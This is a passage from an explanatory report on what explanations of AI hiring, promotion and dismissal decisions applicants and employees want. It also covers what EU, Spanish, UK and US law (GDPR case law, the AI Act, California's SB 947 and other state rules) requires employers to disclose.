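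A comparison with other candidates can be even less specific about the system. In the experiment in *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), one version of a rejection letter explained that the top candidates for a marketing job had at least 15 years of experience in the field, plus senior management and industry experience. Participants read this justification whether they were told that an AI or a human recruiter had made the decision. It gives a reason for preferring other people, but the applicant can't learn from it how the AI assessed her. Earlier studies cited in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* found that rejected applicants thought less of themselves when employers told them how their test scores compared with those of successful applicants.

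### Why the employer built the system

None of the explanations so far would help the employee understand why absences count against her at all. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes process-centric explanations for questions of this kind. These describe the choices people made while developing and deploying a system, and why they made them. The choices include what to predict, which data to use, whom the data leave out, and whether to accept an opaque model because it is more accurate.

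Process-centric explanations differ from data-centric ones by including the reasons for developers' choices. Data-centric explanations describe the training data, including its source, the people it covers and any known problems. A data-centric explanation might report that the company based its formula on the records of 400 past employees. A process-centric one would add why the company chose those employees and whom the choice might harm. Developers already document their data and models in datasheets and model cards, but mostly for other developers and for customers. Yurrita and colleagues want explanations written for the people affected by decisions and their legal representatives.

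In the promotion case, the company might write, "We introduced the score to reduce favouritism. We count every absence because our payroll records do not show the reason for it, and we know that this may disadvantage people who have been ill. The head of HR reviews the formula each year." The employee would learn from this that sick days count as absences, which she couldn't learn from any of the earlier explanations. She would also know whom to approach, but she still wouldn't know her own score or what had lowered it.

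Such an account requires that people had reasons for their decisions and wrote them down. Yurrita and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because data scientists may not realise that a routine step, such as removing unusual records, involves a judgement that has consequences for minorities. Several teams also negotiate how a system should work, and an organisation has to give them time and incentives to document their decisions. The proposal comes from a vision paper, which does not settle how to test whether such explanations help anyone contest a decision.

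### Reasons written by a language model

Employers can now have a language model write the explanation. Given an employee's record, it might produce, "You are a strong performer. To be ready for promotion, you would benefit from broader project experience and more consistent attendance." The employee could read this more easily than a list of attributions and could ask follow-up questions, but she would not learn her score, the cutoff or how much each factor counted. The model could just as fluently have recommended "more visible leadership", even though the scoring formula doesn't include it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the system's output, however clear or unclear it is.

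*Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot for job seekers made up of three language-model agents. A "recruiter" rates how well the applicant's profile fits a job and points out gaps, a "mentor" emphasises strengths and suggests improvements, and a "moderator" resolves their disagreements and gives a final recommendation with reasons. Twenty job seekers who tried the prototype rated it as more actionable than conventional hiring, in which applicants often receive no explanation. However, the agents explain only their own assessment, so they cannot tell an applicant why a company rejected her.

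### Models simple enough to read

An employer doesn't need a separate explanation if it uses a model that people can read directly. Durak calls such models "glass-box" models and gives regressions and decision trees as examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a person, in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. It can show how factors combine, for instance that performance falls when high demands coincide with low autonomy.

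The invented promotion formula is a readable model. If the company gave the employee the formula and her four figures, she could recalculate her score of 64, work out every counterfactual and see that the system had counted four projects. No other explanation here gives her as much information about her own score, though some employees would need help with the arithmetic. But she would not learn why a day of absence lowers the score by a point, whether her supervisor's rating was fair, or whether people who score 70 do better after promotion than people who score 64.

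The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her case is fairly strong for promotions, where a complex model would probably be little more accurate than a simple one because there are so few records of past staff to learn from. The case is weaker for video interviews, because no short formula can take images and sound as inputs.

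### What rejected applicants want to know

*Information That Matters* (2024) treats an explanation as good when it meets the recipient's information needs. Few studies have asked applicants about those needs. The most direct evidence is the Australian survey in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* The researchers invited nearly 13,000 people who had applied for jobs through FlexCareers, a platform for flexible work, and 141 completed the survey. Because only about 1% responded, people who were upset about a rejection are probably overrepresented. The questions were about rejections in general, whether or not the employer had used AI.

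Only 29% of respondents said that an employer had explained an unsuccessful application. The first question about what an explanation should contain was open-ended, and 130 people answered it. Of these, 53% wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful, 27% wanted to know how to improve, and 12% asked about other applicants. Thirteen people asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". One suggested that an employer who thought an applicant wanted too much money should say so.

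Respondents then chose one item from a list of seven. Of the 133 who answered, 39% chose how their profile would need to change, 26% chose the main factors the employer used to distinguish between applicants, and 24% chose the characteristics of the successful applicants. Nobody chose the successful applicant's gender. The researchers match these three preferences with counterfactuals, feature importance and summary statistics, respectively.

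The list did not include the reason the employer had rejected that particular applicant, which is what most people had asked for in their own words. The nearest item was the main factors, which might be the same for everyone. Some people who wanted to know why they had been rejected may therefore have settled for advice on how to succeed, so their choices do not establish that applicants prefer counterfactuals.

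Before designing their chatbot, Bhattacharya and Verbert interviewed four job seekers, who asked for a score showing how well they fit the job, the reasoning behind the score, and specific changes to make. One was a senior staff engineer who had been turned down three times for a manager role. The engineer contacted the hiring manager on LinkedIn and learned that the recruiter had seen no experience of managing people, although the engineer had some. The engineer concluded that AI should help applicants change their CVs to get past the screening, but could also have used the information to ask the company to reconsider.

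Another of the four suspected that some advertised jobs were really for internal candidates, and several people in the Australian survey wanted to know whether an internal candidate had been hired. If a job was really for an internal candidate, no attribution or counterfactual based on the applicant's CV would give the actual reason for the rejection.

Other studies measure which explanations make people more willing to accept a system. *Explainability and the intention to use AI-based conversational agents* (Fleiß, Bäck and Thalmann, 2020) reports a survey of 490 people in Germany and Austria, with quotas to make the sample representative. Participants imagined that a chatbot had rejected their job application, and they judged seven versions of the rejection in random order. One version gave no explanation. The others gave a list of three criteria, a chart comparing the applicant's score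 with the average of other applicants, or a decision tree with the path to rejection highlighted. Each type of explanation came in two forms, one about soft skills such as teamwork and one about verifiable qualifications such as work experience and command of English.

In preliminary results, explanations made people more willing to use such a chatbot. According to *Rejected by an AI?*, the group's 2024 article indicates that the most effective explanations refer to objective criteria and compare the applicant with other candidates. This appears to conflict with the Australian survey, where only 12% asked about other applicants unprompted, but the two studies asked different questions. A comparison based on years of experience may persuade people that a rejection was objective without giving them the information they would have asked for.

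Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much job seekers value an explanation compared with other protections. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers online and asked each to choose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit.

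| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that job seekers chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent party audits for bias | 6.8 |

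Respondents valued explanations about as much as the option of a human evaluation from the start, and less than half as much as having a human decide. They did not value explanations noticeably more when the system wrongly rejected more people. If applicants wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should have. But the choices were hypothetical, and every protection was free. Wang and colleagues also described the explanation only as "meaningful", so respondents had to imagine its content. The result therefore doesn't show whether they would have valued a counterfactual, a set of attributions or a comparison with the person who got the job.

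## What European and British law requires employers to explain

An employee who is denied a promotion because of a score has the strongest claim to an explanation if the score decided the outcome without human review. That claim comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions managers make with the help of AI, though it is unclear how many employers it binds yet. Employees in Spain and platform workers have further rights, and Britain has rewritten its version of the GDPR.

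### Rights under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and regulators' guidelines add decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity. Article 22 almost certainly applies in the invented promotion case if no manager reviews the scores.

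An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis at work because people who need a job cannot easily refuse. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not specify how the employer should conduct this review or when it must change the outcome.

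Articles 13 and 14 require an employer to give a person information about how it uses her data, even if she doesn't ask. Article 13 applies when the employer collects the data from her, and Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a recruiter. Article 15 lets her request the information, including after the decision, and the employer normally has a month to reply. For decisions under Article 22, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her.

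Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase entitles people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals do not create rights by themselves. In litigation brought by ride-hailing drivers, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights that factors carried across all cases. According to Górski, Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

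Some rights apply even if a manager made the decision. Under Article 15, the employee can obtain a copy of her personal data, which would include her score and her supervisor's rating. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a supervisor's assessment is hard to distinguish from that. She can also have inaccurate data corrected, which would help if the system had missed a project, but probably not if she just thought her rating should have been higher.

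### When a score counts as a decision

Employers often buy scores from other companies, so a person who wants an explanation may not know whom to ask. The Court of Justice considered this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

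The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because only the lender would have had a duty to provide the information SCHUFA held, and the lender would not have had it.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores applicants with a personality test and sells the scores to employers who reject nearly everyone below a cutoff. Applicants could then demand an explanation from the test company. More commonly, a software vendor processes applications on the employer's instructions, and the employer remains responsible. The judgment does not define how heavily a recipient must rely on a score. It probably does not cover an employer that weighs a test result alongside interviews and references.

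### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer could not afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the Federal Administrative Court found that it had not done so adequately. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that finding, so the customer went to a Viennese court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

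The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must allow people to understand which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively give their views on a decision or contest it if they do not understand the reasons for it.

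The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. But telling the employee only that two more projects would have earned her the promotion would probably not be enough, because it leaves out her absences. The judgment does not clearly entitle her to know why the company counts absences at all.

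Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. An employer can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing its vendor's trade secrets. But the applicant may have to bring a complaint before an authority or court examines the claim of secrecy, and may still not see the formula. Górski reports that courts in several countries have refused to give people enough information to recalculate their scores.

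### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, so an applicant would ask the employer and not the vendor. The right applies only if the employer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

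Annex III includes systems for filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, but never those that profile people. A system that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not qualify.

The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For the promotion, the company might write, "The score determined the shortlist, and the head of HR chose from it. You were not on it, mainly because of your absences and the number of projects you had completed." The employee would learn how much the company relied on the system, which she could not learn from a description of the formula. But Article 86 does not clearly require the company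 to disclose the cutoff or what would have changed the outcome.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a manager made the decision rather than just approving the system's output, but it gives the person no right to human intervention or to contest the outcome. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated decisions.

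### Which dates apply

Sources give conflicting dates for when the AI Act applies, partly because lawmakers changed the timetable days before most of the Act was due to apply, and partly because of terminology. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law's "entry into force" often only begins a transition period, and that regulators can enforce a rule from its date of "application". The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with a general application date of 2 August 2026.

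*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the EU's AI Act until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, which include employment systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026. The postponed sections contain the main duties of vendors and employers. They require human oversight, and employers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

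SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the AI Act's general application date has not changed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the law it has applied since 2 August 2026. This reading also fits the reasons for the postponement, because lawmakers were concerned that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and an employer can explain a decision to an applicant without either.

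An employer could still argue that Article 86 has no effect yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which is not postponed. Her reading is closer to the purpose of the right, but the employer's is plausible enough that a court would have to decide.

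A grace period for older systems creates a more lasting problem. If a system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules apply, Article 111(2) makes the Act binding on its "operators", which include employers that use the system as well as vendors that supply it, only once its design changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt an employer from Article 86 for as long as it uses an old ranking tool without significantly changing its design. The preamble to the new regulation supports a narrower reading, because it discusses the grace period mainly in terms of product requirements and certification. Under either reading, public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030.

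For now, applicants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. They may not know they have reason to use it, because the AI Act will not require employers to tell them about a high-risk system until December 2027.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, gives much stronger rights to people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, including many who are self-employed. Platforms must tell them what kinds of decisions their systems make or support, what main parameters those systems use, and the relative importance of those parameters. A person can also get an explanation of an individual decision and discuss it with a contact person with the competence and authority to do so.

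The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, including restricting or closing an account or refusing payment, by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. A human must make any decision to close an account. These rules connect the explanation to a procedure for changing the decision, with deadlines that the GDPR lacks.

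Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A courier in a country that missed the deadline therefore cannot rely on the directive alone to demand a written statement of reasons from the platform.

### Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026

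Spain has gone further than the EU for ordinary employees. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Royal Decree 723/2026 took effect on 5 October 2026 and generally covers employment lasting more than four weeks. Employers must tell each employee in writing that automated decision-making systems exist. If these systems feed into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain their guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

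New employees must receive this information before they start work. Existing employees can request it, and the employer has 30 working days to reply. The employer must describe the algorithm's rules in concrete terms, though for some other items it can refer staff to the law or a collective agreement.

The decree requires a global explanation. The employee who scored 64 would learn that absences lower the score, but the decree does not entitle her to know how many points her own absences took off. In a March 2026 memorandum on the draft, the labour ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026) said the aim was to make working conditions predictable. This matches the part of Vredenburgh's argument about planning.

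The decree does nothing for rejected applicants, since they never become employees. Works councils may be able to help them. An amendment to Spain's Workers' Statute (BOE, 2021) entitles works councils to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment. A works council could object to a discriminatory criterion in a hiring system, though applicants have no say in whether it does.

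### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Employers no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to make most significant decisions automatically. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

An employer that automates a decision must still give the person information about it, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The British right of access still includes meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The change therefore gives employers more freedom to automate rejections, but applicants keep the right to challenge them.

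Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, but neither ruling binds them because both came after Britain left the EU. The AI Act is not part of British law.

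### A manager who approves a ranking in seconds

Suppose a company receives 300 applications and software ranks them. A manager looks at the list for eight seconds and approves the top ten for interview without looking at any CVs. The applicant ranked 40th is rejected, and formally a human made that decision.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" algorithmic decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do better. European regulators' guidelines on the GDPR require more than token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. Eight seconds is too short to consider even one application properly, so Article 22 probably applies. *SCHUFA* strengthens the applicant's case because the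 manager relied only on the ranking. Spain's data protection agency has taken a similar position. Rijo reports that it told one company to arrange real human review before switching on a tool for screening applications.

| Rule | Does it cover this rejection? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and information on the logic | Probably, because the approval was a formality | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest |
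| GDPR, access to personal data | Yes, whoever decided | A copy of her data, including her score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes by its wording, but the date and grace period leave doubt | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Platform Work Directive | No, though it would cover a similar decision about someone already working for a platform | For platform workers, an explanation and, for serious decisions, written reasons and review |
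| Royal Decree 723/2026 | No, because she is not an employee | For employees, the system's criteria and rules |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably, if she applied in Britain | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |

The applicant's main difficulty is proving how her application was reviewed. The rejection letter might say that a hiring manager reviewed the ranking, but she cannot see that the review took eight seconds. The Court of Justice ruled in *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023) that people can find out when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not who did. She could therefore ask when anyone opened her application, and a reply that nobody did would be strong evidence that no one had properly reviewed it.

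The case would be harder if the manager spent an hour on the list, read several applications and still approved the software's top ten. The manager may have exercised judgement or simply deferred to the ranking. The GDPR's rights on automated decisions could then no longer apply, even though the ranking had the same effect on the applicant. Article 86 was written to cover this gap, so the uncertainty over its dates matters most for employers that keep a manager involved.

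### Whether the law should require a justification

Górski argues that even a correct technical explanation is often useless to the person who receives it. When researchers showed lawyers passages in which software had highlighted the words that most influenced its classification, the lawyers did not know how to interpret them. Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a company meets a formal duty this way without giving people anything they can act on.

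Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the applicable law and show how they lead to the verdict, but is not expected to describe the brain activity behind it. A Polish court that relies on an expert's opinion cannot justify its judgment merely by stating that the expert reached that conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to do more than cite the score. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a justification that connects the facts of the case to legal and contractual rules through a chain of argument. Despite the article's title, Górski wants people to receive this justification in addition to technical information.

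Górski makes the argument for credit scoring, where EU consumer law gives borrowers a specific right to an explanation. The argument does not transfer fully to employment. Lenders must assess whether a borrower can repay, which gives borrowers a legal standard to argue from. Employers generally have wide discretion over whom to promote, as long as they do not discriminate or break an agreement, so a rejected employee might find it hard to say which legal standard the employer's reasons failed to meet.

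The best reply is that a justification can be persuasive without describing how the decision was made. Judges' reasons are useful partly because a higher court can check them against the evidence and the law. An employer could write that it promoted the candidate with the most relevant experience when the score had in fact depended on absences. The employee could then contest the stated reason without ever discovering the real one. *Dun & Bradstreet*, which Górski's article does not discuss, requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and it also rules out the unexplained formulas that Górski objects to. Górski's own example of an explanation that helps people contest decisions is one showing that a model discriminates by age, which is information about how the model works.

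Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented claims. These justifications would be easy to produce, but they could be as unfaithful as other explanations written by a language model. To justify the decision faithfully in the promotion case, the employer would have to tell the employee that her absences lowered her score and defend taking a point off anyone for a day's absence.

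## What American law requires employers to disclose

No federal law gives American employees or applicants a general right to an explanation of an AI decision. Most employees work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, provided the real reason is not illegal. The rights that do exist come mainly from a few states and cities. Some entitle people to notice that an employer uses AI, or has used it on them. Some entitle them to the reasons for a decision that went against them. Others let them see the data about them, correct it, or appeal to somebody who can change the outcome.

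| Rule | Notice | Reasons | Her own data | Correction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947, for discipline and dismissal | After the decision | No | A description | No | No |
| California's privacy rules | Before use | The system's logic and its role in the decision | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect | Before the decision | Yes | Types and sources | Yes | Yes |
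| Illinois Human Rights Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144, for hiring and promotion | Before use | No | Types and sources | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it covers AI scores | Before and after | No | A copy of the report | Yes | No |

### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes the bill, which McNerney wrote, as the first of its kind in the country. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers only discipline and dismissal, so it would not help a rejected applicant or the employee in the invented promotion case. It applies to public bodies as well as companies, but it leaves out the independent contractors whom earlier drafts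 covered.

The law concerns automated decision systems, meaning software that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it has four duties:

1. It must have a person corroborate the decision.
2. It must not use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
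3. It must give the employee a written notice when it tells her the decision.
4. If she asks, it must give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

The notice must be a separate document in plain language. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact for more information about the decision and her right to the data description, and state that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

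None of this is a reason for the decision. An employer could send the same letter to everyone it dismisses and change only the name. The law does not specify what the contact person has to tell her, and it does not give her an appeal. She can point out a mistake, but the employer has no duty under this law to reconsider.

*SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a case that shows why these omissions matter. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and drivers lost bonuses because the system penalised them when other cars cut them off. If a company dismissed a driver because of such a system, her notice would not mention her driving. If she asked about her data, she might learn that the cameras had recorded five cases of following too closely. She might then guess what had gone wrong, but she would need the dates or the footage to prove it, and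 the "description" she received may include neither.

The reviewer might catch the mistake first by watching the footage, which would show the other cars. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data the system used, and a reviewer who read only the log would find five incidents and confirm the error.

The notice duty also depends on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. The employer first judges whether it relied primarily on the system, and an employee who receives no notice may never suspect that it did. The burden of proof helps in cases about sole reliance or missing corroboration. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, recommends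 documenting each human review.

The wording has a flaw, however. The burden shifts once someone shows that the employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase that does not mention dismissal. "Deactivation", which means closing a gig worker's account, appears to be left over from an earlier draft. An employer could argue that the burden never shifts in dismissal cases, but a court would probably reject this because the rest of the quoted sentence refers to termination.

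Employees cannot sue under SB 947. Only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce it, and they can seek a civil penalty of $500 per violation, injunctions and punitive damages. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### The rights that legislators removed

McNerney's previous bill, SB 7, once included the right to appeal that SB 947 lacks. Under the July 2025 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), a worker would have had 30 days to appeal against discipline or dismissal, and 15 more if she requested information first. She could submit evidence and see the evidence the employer's reviewer had used. Someone who had the authority to overturn the decision and had taken no part in it would reconsider it, and the employer would have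 to explain the result within 14 business days. If she won, the employer would have 21 business days to reinstate her or erase the discipline from her record. She could also correct errors in the data and sue.

According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7*, the Assembly removed the rights to appeal, correct errors and sue. The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would still have required employers to tell workers about a right to "access and correct" their data, although the bill no longer created a right to correct it. It also kept some disclosures that SB 947 lacks. Employers would have had to tell staff about a system before using it, including any parameters known to affect its output disproportionately, and tell applicants when they used one in hiring.

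Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He objected to requiring notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to restricting the use of customer ratings, and he wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy rules worked. The bill no longer included the appeal, so the veto was not a decision about it. He signed SB 947 less than a year later, before employers had to comply with those privacy rules, so nobody could have assessed them by then.

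Amendments also removed rights from SB 947. Under the April 2026 draft, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an employee could have asked for the specific inputs, the system's output about her, the evidence that corroborated it, the product's name and any completed impact assessment. She could also have sued. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators first removed the right to sue and later replaced the right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description. The van driver would have been in a much stronger position under the April draft, because she could have compared each recorded incident with what happened on the road.

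### California's privacy and civil-rights rules

The rules that Newsom wanted to assess come closer to requiring an explanation. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*). Employers must comply with the parts on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Littler, the rules generally bind only medium-sized and large for-profit employers. They apply to "significant decisions", which include decisions about employment opportunities and pay, according to National Law Review, so unlike SB 947 they cover hiring and promotion.

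An employer must describe the system and its purpose before using it. If an applicant or employee later requests access, the employer must explain the system's logic and how it used the output to decide about her. The employee who scored 64 should learn that absences counted against her, though the employer can withhold trade secrets and might not disclose the weights. California's privacy act also lets her correct inaccurate personal data, a right that employees and applicants have had since January 2023.

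The regulations published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) include deadlines for answering appeals, but not everyone can appeal. Employers must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, unless they let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For hiring, work assignment and pay, employers need not offer either option if the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant might therefore be entitled to an explanation of the system's logic but have no right under these rules to make anyone reconsider her application.

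The larger limitation is that the rules apply only when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* emphasises in its replies to public comments. A decision falls outside them if a person who understands the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. SB 947 requires a human to corroborate a dismissal decision, and if that person does the job thoroughly, the privacy rules no longer apply. The employee is then better protected against a mistake, but she loses her right to learn about the system's logic and has only SB 947's notice and data description.

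The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 per intentional violation, and individuals cannot sue over the provisions on automated decisions.

California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, clarify that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes how screening candidates with AI is becoming more complex for employers. The rules don't entitle applicants to an explanation, but if an applicant sues for discrimination, her lawyers can demand the records. This helps only applicants who already have some reason to suspect discrimination.

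### Other states and New York City

Colorado's AI law of 2024, SB 24-205, offered individuals the most. After an adverse decision, an employer would have had to state the principal reasons, including how, and how much, the AI had contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. The person could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect, so older guides to Colorado law describe rights that never came into force. The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It appears to keep weaker forms of explanation after an adverse decision, correction of factual errors, and human review.

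Illinois mainly requires notice. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to disclose that they use AI for purposes such as recruitment, promotion, discipline and discharge. An older law on video interviews goes a little further by requiring employers, before the interview, to explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and to get the applicant's consent. This explanation is only global, and applicants receive it before any score exists.

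New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must notify candidates who live in the city and list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They must also publish a summary of an independent bias audit, which compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool does not assist "substantially" enough to be covered, and outsiders cannot check that decision.

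Some states also require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 951 on the same day as SB 947. Employers that already had to give advance notice of mass layoffs must now disclose when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. Connecticut also requires employers to disclose a connection with AI when they report layoffs. A worker can learn from these notices that software has replaced her job, but not whether software selected her for dismissal over a colleague.

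### Kistler v. Eightfold

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, could give applicants more than most of these rules. It regulates companies that compile reports on people, including the background checks that employers buy. In January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a proposed class action in a California state court against Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for large employers. They argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Act. According to their complaint, Eightfold gathered information about applicants and rated their likely success from 0 to 5 without their knowledge. Eightfold disputes this and says it works with data supplied by applicants and employers.

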